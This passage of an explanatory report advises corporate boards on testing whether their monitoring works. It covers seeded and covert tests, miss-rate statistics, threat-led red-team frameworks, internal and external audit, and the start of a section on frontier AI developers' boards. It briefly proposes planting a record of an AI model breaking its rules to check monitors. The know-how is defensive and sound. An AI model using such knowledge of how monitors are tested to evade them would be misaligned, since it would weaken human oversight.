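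Mandiant's clients are not typical companies either, since they had break-ins serious enough that they hired investigators. The figures are useful as a rough comparison, but a board shouldn't take a lag below 11 days as evidence that its own monitoring works.

### Five links at 90%

A warning passes through a sensor, an alert, triage, escalation and a board report before it reaches the directors. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the directors would miss roughly two serious events in five.

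Raising the sensor's reliability from 90% to 99% raises the reliability of the whole chain only from 59% to 65%. For the chain to work 90% of the time, every link would have to work about 98% of the time. A company that buys better detection software after every incident but never looks at triage or escalation will therefore improve its monitoring less than it expects.

A second route to the board can help more. Suppose that customers, suppliers or outside researchers notice half of the serious events that the main chain misses, and that the company reliably passes their reports upward. The directors would then hear about 80% of serious events (59% plus half of the remaining 41%). Optus had the start of such a route when five customers reported the failed calls, but the staff who received the reports did not pass them on. A rule that any report of a failed emergency call goes straight to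 a senior engineer would have taken very little effort or money.

### Failures with a shared cause

These calculations assume that the links fail independently, but real links rarely do. At Equifax, poor certificate management affected 79 certificates used to monitor important domains. A company that counted each monitored domain as a separate safeguard would have greatly overestimated its protection.

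The same problem arises when one team runs a monitor and also writes the report on whether it works. Suppose the monitor is broken in 10% of quarters and the report is wrong about the monitor in 10% of quarters. If the two fail independently, the monitor is broken and the report says it is fine in only 1% of quarters. But suppose that in 5% of quarters a shared cause, such as a staff shortage, both breaks the monitor and stops the team from checking it, and that independent causes account for the rest of each 10%. Both then fail together in about 5.3% of quarters, more than five times as often, although each still fails in only 10% of quarters.

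Shared causes have the opposite effect on a chain in which every link has to work:

| | Independent failures | Shared cause in 5% of quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each link works | 90% | 90% |
| All five links work | 59% | 72% |
| Monitor and report on it both fail | 1% | 5.3% |

When links share causes of failure, they tend to fail in the same quarters, so there are more quarters in which the whole chain works. The 59% is therefore too low if the links share causes and each really works 90% of the time. But a board relies on checks and backups to catch failures in the chain, and a shared cause makes these much less useful. In the extreme case, where the report is wrong whenever the monitor is broken, the report is no better than having no check at all.

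Giving the check to another team removes some of the reasons it might fail along with the monitoring, such as a manager who doesn't want to admit a mistake, but not all of them. Telstra was a separate company with its own staff and dashboards, and it still missed the Optus outage. The 66 extra calls were too few to stand out in Telstra's figures, just as the failed calls were in Optus's. Optus needed a check that measured something else, such as whether a test call connected.

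## How to test whether a monitor works

In February 2019, SolarWinds executives told a board committee that the company had used its incident response process 94 times the year before, according to a complaint that the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed. That process starts only after somebody detects a problem, so directors could take the figure as a sign that staff were detecting problems and dealing with them, but they couldn't learn from it how many had gone undetected.

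The executives would have reported 94 incidents in 2018 whether the monitoring missed 10% of all incidents (about ten), half (another 94) or 90% (nearly 850). A trend wouldn't have helped much either. A rise to 150 the following year could mean more attacks, better detection or a new tool that raises false alarms, and a fall to 40 could mean a safer company or a failed sensor.

To measure a monitor's miss rate, a company needs some events that it knows about without the monitor's help. It can wait for outsiders to report them, as customers did at Optus, but by then the harm has started. It can instead create harmless test events.

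### Planting something to find

In a seeded test, somebody plants a harmless example of what a monitor should catch and checks whether the monitor catches it. Boeing has used seeded tests for debris, the objects that workers leave inside an aircraft during assembly. Debris can damage aircraft, and Boeing was embarrassed in 2020 when some was found in the fuel tanks of 737 MAX jets. The head of the 737 programme told employees that even one such lapse was too many (Fortune, 2020).

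In Boeing's "Gold Coin" programme, staff put debris on an aircraft for inspectors to find. According to Zurn, a June 2022 report to the board's safety committee listed the programme's expansion among the successful actions against debris. Her opinion does not give the share of planted debris that inspectors found, which directors would have needed to judge the inspections.

With a catch rate, they could also have estimated how much real debris the inspectors missed. Suppose inspectors find 18 of 20 planted objects, a catch rate of 90%, and also find 45 pieces of real debris. If real debris is as easy to find as the planted objects, there were about 50 pieces (45 ÷ 0.9), and five are still in the aircraft. But if the planted objects are shiny and the real debris is not, inspectors may catch only 60% of the real pieces. In that case there were about 75 pieces, and 30 are still in the aircraft.

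The same method works for computer systems. A tester could plant a harmless file that the antivirus software should flag, or copy invented customer records to see whether anyone asks why. At an AI developer, a tester could plant a record of a model breaking its rules. The tester should note when the event happened, when the alert appeared, when someone opened it and how far up the company it went. If the software raises an alert within a minute but no one reads it for three days, the company has a triage problem.

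Every planted item also needs to be recorded on a list, with a person responsible for removing it. If Boeing's inspectors miss a planted object, it is real debris until someone takes it out. In a computer network, somebody who knows about the test has to be ready to stop the test before the security team responds by shutting down a payment system.

Seeded tests reveal a dead monitor much faster than waiting does. In the earlier example, eight clean quarters raised the directors' estimate of the chance that their monitor was dead from 20% to only about 35%. If a working monitor misses 10% of events, one missed seeded event would raise that estimate from 20% to about 71%, and a second to about 96%. If the monitor detects a seeded event, directors know that it was working that day.

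### Covert tests at US airports

Undercover testers check the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) by trying to get mock weapons and explosives past its airport screeners. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, June 2015) reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. In one test, the sensor set off an alarm, but the staff who responded did not find the fake explosive.

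The figure came from unnamed officials, and the public can't check it because the government classifies the results. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, told senators that September that auditors had run them at eight airports (Roth, 2015, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*). Fishel and colleagues had described specialist "Red Teams" and failures at dozens of airports, so their sources were probably wrong about some details and may have been wrong about the figure too. But Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport, so the failure rate was presumably high.

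Roth's auditors had no special knowledge or training, so the objection that the tests were unrealistically hard is much weaker for their 2015 tests than for those run by TSA's own testers. In 2013, TSA's head had called the agency's testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly where the weaknesses were.

The Secretary of Homeland Security called in TSA's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results and ordered a plan to correct the failures. The agency then changed its leadership, training and procedures. The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that screening had failed more than half the time and that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". If both leaked figures are right, the catch rate rose from about 4% to about 20%. That would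 be a real improvement if the two rounds of tests were equally hard, but outsiders can't tell whether they were. The inspector general made eight more recommendations, also classified, according to Fortune (2017). By June 2019, the office had found vulnerabilities in all four covert tests it had run since 2014, according to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the office's statement to the House of Representatives.

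Roth told a House subcommittee that TSA's own covert tests had shown similar failures before 2015, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. The agency lacked an effective way to fix the problems its tests found. It set up a process for this in 2015, and its testers submitted nine vulnerabilities over the next three years. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of them, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). In some cases, TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should deal with the problem.

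GAO recommended deadlines, and TSA's revised process requires it to name an owner for each vulnerability within 60 days, review progress every quarter and refer late repairs to its top leaders. A company's board could adopt the same three rules for any seeded test that a monitor fails.

### How many tests are enough

Passing one test shows that a monitor is running, but it may still miss many of the problems it is meant to detect. The more often the monitor is tested, the more confident a board can be about its miss rate.

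If a monitor misses a share p of events, it detects n independent test events in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The bound is about 10% after 30 tests without a miss, and about 1% after 300. A monitor with a miss rate above the bound could still pass every test, but the chance of that is less than 5%. To support a claim that a monitor misses fewer than one event in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 tests without a miss.

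When the monitor misses some of the tests, the exact calculation is longer, but any statistics package can do it:

| Tests | Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 2 | 6.7% | 19.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 9.5% |

A manager who reports that a monitor caught 28 of 30 test events may think of this as a 93% success rate, but the result is also compatible with a monitor that misses almost one event in five. When the result is bad, a small test can be enough to show that a monitor is unacceptable. If screeners really caught only three of 70 test items, the same method puts their miss rate at 89% or more.

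These bounds assume that the tests are independent and resemble real events. Planting 300 copies of the same file on the same afternoon is closer to one test than to 300, because a monitor that catches the first copy will probably catch the rest.

Software can easily run thousands of tests on a sensor, but staff can't be tested nearly as often, because an analyst who has to investigate 3,000 fake alerts has less time for real ones. A company may therefore know its sensors' miss rate quite precisely but have only a rough idea of how often its staff respond to alerts. It should report the two figures to the board separately.

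### How often to test

A monitor can stop working the day after it passes a test. If nobody notices until the next test, the time it spends out of service depends on how often it fails and how often staff test it.

Suppose a monitor fails silently at an average rate of λ times a year, and staff test it every T years. A failure is equally likely to come at any point between two tests, so the monitor is dead for T/2 on average before the next test reveals it. It is therefore dead for about λT/2 of the time, provided that λT is small. For a monitor that fails once in five years (λ = 0.2), the results are:

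| Time between tests | Share of time dead | Dead time per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 9% | 34 days |
| Three months | 2.5% | 9 days |
| One week | 0.2% | 17 hours |
| One day | 0.03% | 2.4 hours |

(For yearly tests, the simple formula gives 10%. The exact figure is slightly lower because a monitor that has already died can't die again before the test.)

The table's figures apply only if a test always detects a dead monitor and staff fix it at once. If repairs take a month, they add about 1.7 percentage points (0.2 × 1/12). A company that tests weekly but takes a month to repair its monitors would gain much more from faster repairs than from daily tests.

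A heartbeat is a signal that a sensor sends at short, regular intervals, such as once a minute, to show that it is running. If the signal stops, another system raises an alarm. This is in effect a test with a very small T, so somebody can find out within a few minutes that a sensor has crashed or lost its connection. The alarm for missing logs in the earlier payment-system example works the same way.

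However, a simple heartbeat shows only that the sensor is running. Equifax's device kept running with an expired certificate, so it could have sent a signal every minute for more than a year without reading any encrypted traffic. A better heartbeat sends a harmless test event through the sensor every hour and checks that an alert reaches the analysts' queue. If the test event had been encrypted, as the attackers' traffic was, those alerts would have stopped as soon as the certificate expired.

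The system that checks for the regular "heartbeat" signals from sensors can fail too. Staff can test it by switching off a sensor and timing how long it takes someone to call about it.

### Simulated attacks on live systems

Seeded tests usually check one monitor at a time, but a real attacker goes through several systems and may be stopped or missed at any of them. EU law requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led tests, which cover the whole route because the testers try to reach a firm's most important systems.

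The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the main European method, called TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) divides the work as follows:

| Party | Role | Knows about the test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority, such as a central bank | Decides which firms to test, then guides and monitors the test | Yes |
| Control team, a few of the firm's staff | Manages the test and its risks | Yes |
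| Threat intelligence provider | Identifies likely attackers and their methods | Yes |
| Red team | Carries out the simulated attack | Yes |
| Blue team, the firm's security staff | Detects and responds to attacks as usual | No |

The firm is responsible for managing the test from start to finish. The blue team must not know about the test, because otherwise it would measure how well staff perform when they expect an attack. The red team works on the live systems that customers depend on, which makes the test realistic but could also crash a system or expose data, so the framework requires experienced testers and continuous risk management.

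In November 2025, the ECB published a guide to using TIBER-EU for the large banks it supervises, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*.

Guidance from the ECB (2025) lists what a summary report on a test should contain. Directors will probably find these parts the most useful:

- the flags, or agreed targets, that the testers did and did not reach;
- what the blue team detected, if anything;
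- any "leg-ups", meaning help that the firm gave the testers, such as access to a system they could not enter themselves;
- the root causes of the successful attacks.

Directors should interpret the results in light of any leg-ups the testers received. If the testers reached the payment system only after the firm let them into its network, the firm's outer defences held. But if the blue team then failed to notice them inside, it would probably also miss a dishonest employee or an attacker with a stolen password. Without the leg-up, the test might have ended at the outer defences and not revealed that weakness.

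A TIBER-EU test has no pass mark, so a manager who tells the board only that the company "passed" leaves out the information the test was meant to provide.

A threat-led test also cannot measure a miss rate precisely. If testers run three attacks and the blue team detects all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 63%. The framework treats one test every three years as normal because of the cost. If a monitor fails on average once in five years and is checked only by these tests, it would be out of operation about a quarter of the time. Boards therefore need frequent seeded tests to check that monitors are still working, as well as threat-led tests to learn how far an attacker could get.

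The UK has a similar scheme, CBEST, which the Bank of England and two other financial regulators run for the most important firms. A companion scheme, STAR-FS, has offered tests to a wider range of firms since 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, an annual summary of findings written partly for board members. The regulators published this edition in January 2026 and added no new requirements, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026).

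The findings mostly concern basic defences, where Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* reports continued gaps. It also lists detection and response among the areas that need attention. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, the weaknesses include slow or incomplete patching and poor control over who can log in to which systems. The tested firms are among the most heavily regulated in the world, so directors elsewhere shouldn't assume that their own companies do better. A board still needs its own company's test results, especially to know whether the security team would notice an intruder.

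### Crisis exercises for the board

Some attacks will succeed even at a well-monitored company, and directors will then have to make decisions with incomplete information. A crisis exercise lets them practise making such decisions in an invented scenario.

Financial supervisors run related exercises on a large scale. In 2024, the ECB gave 109 banks a scenario in which a cyber-attack had got past all preventive measures. It found that banks had plans for responding and recovering but needed to improve them (ECB, 2024). The Bank of England's 2024 exercise dealt with disruption to payments. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025), one message was that important firms should consider how their decisions in a crisis could affect financial stability. For example, a bank that disconnects from a payment network to protect itself may leave other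 banks waiting for money.

A board can run its own exercise in an afternoon. The facilitator might begin with an ambiguous report, such as an unusual transfer of data that could be a backup, and reveal more every 20 minutes. The directors would decide whether to shut down a profitable service, what to tell customers and whether to pay a ransom. An observer should record how long each decision took, who had the authority to make it and what information the directors asked for but couldn't get. These unmet requests are particularly valuable because they show gaps in the company's monitoring.

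To check whether a warning would reach the board, a company can start the exercise with a simulated attack that a tester plants without telling the security team. A few people who know about the test time how long it takes for someone to call the committee's chair. They must also make sure that no one reports the simulated attack to the police or investors. If the chair gets no call within a day, the company has already found the most important problem, which is that warnings don't reach the board in time.

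Exercises may change little unless someone follows up. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026), a study of the ECB's exercise found that banks under closer supervision, such as on-site inspections, increased their investment in security afterwards, while banks under less scrutiny did not change significantly. Capital requirements and public disclosure don't explain the increase, because the ECB had not raised requirements or published individual results. Supervisors may have looked harder at weaker banks, which had more to fix, so scrutiny may not account for the whole difference. Still, the finding fits TSA's experience of identifying vulnerabilities for years without resolving them. A board that schedules a review three months after each exercise would apply some of the same pressure.

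### How tests can mislead

GAO analysed about 15,600 covert tests that TSA ran at airports between late 2016 and early 2018. The results for passenger checkpoints were unreliable, even though chance should have had little effect on national results from that many tests. Teams of local airport staff consistently reported higher detection rates than headquarters teams that ran the same scenarios.

Some screeners evidently knew when a local test was happening. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener told GAO that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The local teams also built many of the test items, so some items were easier to find than others. TSA later concluded that neither the local nor the headquarters results were reliable enough for national analysis. According to GAO, TSA started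 a new programme in March 2020 with specially trained testers and standard test items.

A separate TSA office ran its tests more carefully. It chose airports at random and did not tell the local director until just before a test began. It also tested several checkpoints at the same time and left after one round, because it could not stop word of the test from spreading. A company can similarly choose test times at random, tell only a few people and test several teams at once.

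Secret tests can still cover the wrong events. A 2016 TSA risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through the lanes for passengers who qualify for faster screening. The next year, the office that tests screeners used 30 scenarios, but only one involved those lanes. Its officials had chosen the scenarios using their own judgment about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. A company can make the same mistake if its security team chooses its own tests, because the team will tend to think of attacks it already knows how to detect. The company's risk assessment is a better starting point, and someone outside the team should choose from it.

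Some companies test on a copy of a system to avoid disrupting the real one. This is a sensible first step, but the copy may differ from the real system in a way that affects the result. A copy of Equifax's device with a new certificate would have passed every test while the real device missed the attack. TSB's tests covered only one of its two data centres. For each important monitor, at least some tests have to use the live system, with the usual staff handling the usual number of other alerts.

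Even a realistic test becomes less informative if the company keeps repeating it. Engineers can adjust a monitor until it catches every planted file without making it better at catching other files, and they have a strong reason to do so if their bonuses depend on the score. The more careful TSA office excluded results from officers it had already tested with the same item. A company can similarly keep some test events secret from the people who run the monitor and replace those events regularly.

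TSA also judged some managers partly on how closely their local results matched those from headquarters. This gave them a reason to run honest tests rather than report high scores, but the gap at checkpoints was still too large in early 2018.

Real incidents provide a further check. If a monitor catches 98% of planted events but customers or the police discover half of the company's real incidents first, the planted events are probably too easy to detect.

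### Five questions for directors

A director doesn't need to be a security expert to ask these questions. The answers should come with documents, and the board should be able to ask whoever ran the tests whether the answers are accurate.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
| --- | --- |
| When did someone last plant an event that this monitor should catch, and what happened? | The date, the number of tests and misses, the upper bound on the miss rate, and how long it took for the alert to reach someone who could act |
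| Who chose the test, and who knew about it beforehand? | A tester from outside the team that runs the monitor, and a short list of people who knew |
| Which serious events have we never tested for? | A list based on the company's risk assessment, with a reason for each gap and a note of any tests that used only a copy of the system |
| If this monitor stopped working tonight, when would we find out? | A number of hours or days, the test or heartbeat that would reveal the failure, the person who would receive the alarm, and the usual repair time |
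| What did we fix after the last failed test? | The cause of each miss, the person responsible, the deadline, and the result when someone repeated the test |

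## Internal audit, external audit and certification

Directors who ask how a monitor did in its last test usually get the answer from the team that runs it. That team knows the monitor best, but a bad result reflects poorly on its work, and it tends to test only for attacks it already expects. A board therefore needs someone independent of the people who run the controls to confirm, with evidence, that the controls work. This confirmation is called assurance. Internal auditors, who work for the company, provide some of it, and outside accountants and certification firms provide the rest.

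### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA, the profession's international association, divides the work into three roles:

| Line | Role | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Runs the business and its controls | Analysts who answer security alerts |
| Second | Gives expert advice on risk, monitors it and challenges the first line | A risk team that asks why analysts ignore some alerts |
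| Third | Gives the board independent assurance | Internal auditors who check whether the alerts arrive |

The IIA's Three Lines Model lists information security among the second line's subjects. At many companies, though, the security team also runs the monitoring, so it would have to challenge its own work. The model allows companies to blend the first two lines, but both belong to management, and second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. A report from the CISO is therefore not independent assurance, even if it goes straight to the board.

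The three lines model began in finance. In 2003, the UK's financial regulator noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026). The IIA published its own version in 2013 and updated it in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that the new version keeps the same core structure.

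A more contentious companion statement, also from July, lets the head of internal audit supervise other teams that provide assurance, as long as there are safeguards. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, objects that auditors could then review their own work. IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals thought that sharing duties with the second line did not threaten internal audit's independence. But they were largely judging their own independence. If a company's internal auditors helped to design its monitoring, the board should have someone else audit that monitoring.

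### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the chief audit executive

Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports to the board, in practice usually through the audit committee. The IIA recommends that the chief audit executive report to the chief executive for everyday administration. The board authorises the chief audit executive's appointment and removal, and approves the audit plan and budget. The board and the chief audit executive should meet without management at least once a year, and preferably every quarter.

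The standards' weak point is how the chief audit executive's pay is set. The board gives senior management its input, but the decision stays with executives whose departments internal audit may be about to criticise. An audit committee can fix this by setting the pay itself.

The standards also list warning signs that internal audit has lost its independence. These include managers restricting access to data, narrowing a board-approved audit, cutting the budget too far or pressing auditors to change their findings. Another is an audit of a department whose head the chief audit executive reports to administratively. A chief audit executive who reports to the head of technology is therefore badly placed to audit security monitoring. If the chief audit executive temporarily runs another function, an independent third party has to provide assurance on it during that time and for 12 months afterwards.

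### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an online retailer has a monitor that should raise an alert whenever somebody downloads more than 10,000 customer records at once. The retailer's internal auditors decide to check how the monitor performed from January to June.

The auditors first set the scope, which is every system that holds customer records. They compile the list from purchasing records instead of asking the security team, and find 12 systems. The security team knows about all of them except an email marketing tool that a supplier runs.

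Next they agree on the criteria they will judge the monitor against. The company's security policy requires an alert within 15 minutes of a large download and a recorded decision by an analyst within four hours.

To test the design, the auditors read the alert rule and trace one download through each step. They find two gaps. The rule checks each download separately, so a thief who takes 9,000 records at a time never triggers it, and the marketing tool sends no logs. The IIA's standards advise that fully testing a badly designed control is unlikely to be worthwhile, so the auditors limit their test of the alert's operation to single large downloads from the other 11 systems.

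The auditors then need a sample of large downloads. The security team offers its file of alerts, but that file includes only downloads the monitor caught, so the auditors can't use it to find any the monitor missed. They instead use the databases' own records, which list 1,300 large downloads. Nearly all were legitimate backups and reports, but each should have raised an alert. The auditors choose 60 at random.

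Of these 60, 57 raised an alert on time. The observed miss rate is 5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 12%. All three misses came from the same system, where a software update in March changed the log format. The auditors check that system's other downloads and find that none of the 70 large ones since March raised an alert. Analysts decided on 48 of the 57 alerts within four hours. The other nine all arrived at weekends, and the alert from a test seeded one Sunday also goes unread until Monday.

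The auditors send the draft report to the managers responsible, who can correct factual errors but can't remove findings. The final version goes to the audit committee in July:

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule ignores repeated smaller downloads | Head of security monitoring | 60 days | Auditors download 9,000 invented records three times in a day |
| The marketing tool sends no logs | Head of marketing | 90 days | A large download from the tool raises an alert |
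| One system has raised no alerts since March | Head of infrastructure | 7 days | Auditors check 30 large downloads made after the repair |
| Weekend alerts wait until Monday | CISO | 30 days | Auditors run a seeded test on a weekend they choose |

By late October, three of the four repairs have passed their retests. The marketing tool's supplier still hasn't provided any logs, so the finding on that tool stays open. The committee has to decide whether to pay for the logs, move the data elsewhere or accept the risk.

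### The IIA's cybersecurity requirements

Since 5 February 2026, internal auditors who follow the IIA's standards have had to apply the IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025) whenever they provide assurance on cybersecurity. It lists 17 things to assess: four on governance, six on risk management and seven on controls. If auditors leave one out, they must record why.

Several of the 17 concern monitoring. Auditors must assess whether the company has a process for quickly escalating unacceptable risks, whether its incident process includes detection and is periodically tested, and whether someone periodically evaluates how well the controls work. They must also look at network controls such as intrusion detection.

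The IIA calls this list a minimum, and most items cover only whether the company has "established" something. In early 2017, an auditor could have confirmed that Equifax had a device to inspect its network traffic, even though an expired certificate kept the device from reading encrypted traffic. The item on periodic evaluations might have exposed the problem, but only if the auditor had asked to see an evaluation's results.

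The document also does not require a company to audit its cybersecurity. It applies when cybersecurity is in the audit plan, comes up during another audit or is the subject of a special request. Since the board approves the plan, directors can make sure it includes the most important monitors.

### What outside reports say

Companies also buy assurance from outsiders, often because customers demand it. A report's value depends partly on its level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, an auditor tests enough to give a positive opinion, such as that the controls were effective. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mainly asking questions and looking for anomalies, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the controls were ineffective. A limited review could easily miss a monitor that has stopped working, because the staff who answer the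 questions may not know that it has stopped.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines the controls of a company that provides services to others, such as a cloud software firm. The report gives reasonable assurance and always covers security. The company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to 12 months. It lists the auditor's tests and their results, and directors should read both even if the overall opinion is favourable.

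ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It covers how a company identifies risks, assigns responsibilities, chooses controls and reviews the results. A certification body audits the company and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with follow-up audits at least once a year.

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type I | The controls were suitably designed on one date | Whether they operated effectively |
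| SOC 2 Type II | They also operated effectively over a stated period | What happened after the period, or on systems outside the report |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company manages security as the standard requires, within a stated scope | How many attacks any particular monitor would miss |

Suppose a payroll company receives a Type II report with a favourable opinion and no failed tests. The report covers its payroll platform, the system the company asked the accountants to examine. When customers complain about errors, support staff copy their files into a help-desk tool, which after two years holds the salaries and bank details of 400,000 people. Nobody monitors the tool, so a thief with one stolen password could take everything in it without setting off an alert. Because the report doesn't cover the tool, it would still be accurate, and so would the chief executive's statement to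 the board that the audit was clean.

A director can find gaps in a SOC 2 report's coverage by comparing its description of the system with a list of every system that holds customer data. The board needs some other assurance for any system the report leaves out. It should also check which suppliers the report excludes. If the report excludes a cloud provider's controls, someone at the company has to obtain and read the provider's own report.

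### Two decades of auditing financial controls

There is little public evidence on how often SOC 2 reports miss a serious weakness, but much more on financial controls, which outside auditors have examined at US listed companies since 2004. Congress required these audits in section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

Under section 404(a), management assesses each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting were effective at year-end. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor also gives its own opinion on those controls, which the UK's Provision 29 does not require. Auditors look for material weaknesses, which leave a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error in the accounts. Management can't call the controls effective if there is even one material weakness. Smaller companies don't need the auditor's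 opinion, and most newly listed companies are exempt for up to five years.

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that had lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Companies also have internal costs, which in a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti averaged about $700,000 for those with a single location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. Neither sample represents all listed companies, but the figures give a rough idea of what a yearly audit of controls costs.

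Despite this spending, investors have often received no warning of weak controls. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had control weaknesses when they made accounting errors they later had to correct. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness at the time. The others and their auditors had declared the controls effective. The share reporting a weakness fell over the study period.

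Other counts are similar. Global Compliance News' *Disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015) describes a study of 659 companies that corrected their accounts between 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had disclosed a material weakness before the correction and 314 disclosed one only afterwards, so about 30% of the companies that disclosed a weakness did so beforehand. Weber and Rice worked on this study too, so the samples probably overlap. GAO also cites a 2023 study by Radu and Zanella, in which 34% of companies with unreliable accounts had received an adverse opinion on their controls in time and 66% had received a favourable one.

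These studies include only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. They leave out companies where an auditor found a weakness and managers fixed it before it caused an error, so they don't show that auditors miss two-thirds of all weaknesses. Still, among companies whose controls had failed badly enough to distort the accounts, a clean opinion was about twice as common as a warning.

It is also unclear how much the auditor's opinion reduces errors. Between 2014 and 2016, about 2.7% of mid-sized companies that needed an opinion made material corrections each year, compared with 2.5% of smaller companies that were exempt. Both figures exclude recently listed companies with special exemptions. Smaller companies might be expected to make more errors, so the similar rates suggest that the opinion does little to reduce them. But errors may be less likely to be discovered at companies without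 an opinion.

Companies do not always fix the weaknesses they disclose. In 76% of cases in fiscal 2025 where management reported ineffective controls, the company had also reported ineffective controls before, according to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the requirement for an auditor's opinion. About 81% of listed companies would be exempt, including those that already are, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* (2026). These companies account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. Newly listed companies of any size would be exempt for at least five years. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that exemption would become the default. The SEC could adopt the rule as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company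 Framework*.

### Objections to relying on auditors

Internal auditors may be reluctant to embarrass executives who influence their pay and careers. To protect them, the IIA wants internal auditors to report to the board, meet it in private and keep their jobs unless the board agrees to a dismissal. These protections work better against open interference than against an auditor's wish to stay on good terms with colleagues. Rice and Weber found that companies with new managers or new outside auditors were more likely to report existing weaknesses. This fits the idea that people become less willing to report problems the longer they work together, although companies in trouble may also both replace people and look harder for problems.

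Outside auditors have a different conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. In Rice and Weber's study, companies that paid their auditors more for other services were less likely to report their control weaknesses. Defenders of the system reply that at US listed companies the audit committee, not management, hires the auditor, and that the law bars auditors from selling audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, also inspects auditors' work.

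Inspections seem to affect what auditors do. An audit committee member told GAO that the hours the company's auditor spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB. Fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach had changed. No comparable public body inspects SOC 2 auditors, who are checked mainly by other accounting firms. Even for financial audits, the PCAOB now proposes to drop a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

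Audit firms also have a financial stake in the debate over section 404. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the firms want to protect more than $400 million in fees from the SEC's plan. They may be right that the audits are useful, but academic studies are better evidence than the firms' own statements.

A shortage of expertise is harder to fix with rules. Many accountants could not tell whether a device was reading encrypted traffic. Hiring a specialist for a single audit is probably the best solution for most boards, but someone inside the company still has to understand the findings and fix the problems. Even in accounting, a much older field, 83.6% of management reports of ineffective controls in fiscal 2025 cited too few accounting staff or too little training.

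The last common complaint is that audits become checklists. Cunningham (2025), who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told a House subcommittee that Sarbanes-Oxley "too often prioritizes process over performance". Supporters can point to Protiviti's surveys from 2019 to 2021, in which most respondents named better controls as a main benefit of the auditor's opinion. Several audit committee members also told GAO that it made companies more disciplined. The respondents and committee members had direct experience of the audits, but they were giving impressions, whereas the studies of corrected accounts measured what the audits had missed.

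The complaint is convincing when auditors only confirm that documents and tools exist. The retailer in the earlier example had a written policy, an alert rule and analysts to read the alerts, so it would have passed a checklist audit. Its auditors found the faults because they started from the downloads and looked for any that had raised no alert. An audit committee can ask its auditors which of their tests could reveal an event the monitor missed.

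## What laws and agreements ask of frontier AI developers' boards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on controlling the most capable AI models. The accord gives a board committee a central role. Binding laws on frontier AI in the European Union and several US states mostly regulate companies and give their directors few duties of their own.

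### The accord's four layers

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

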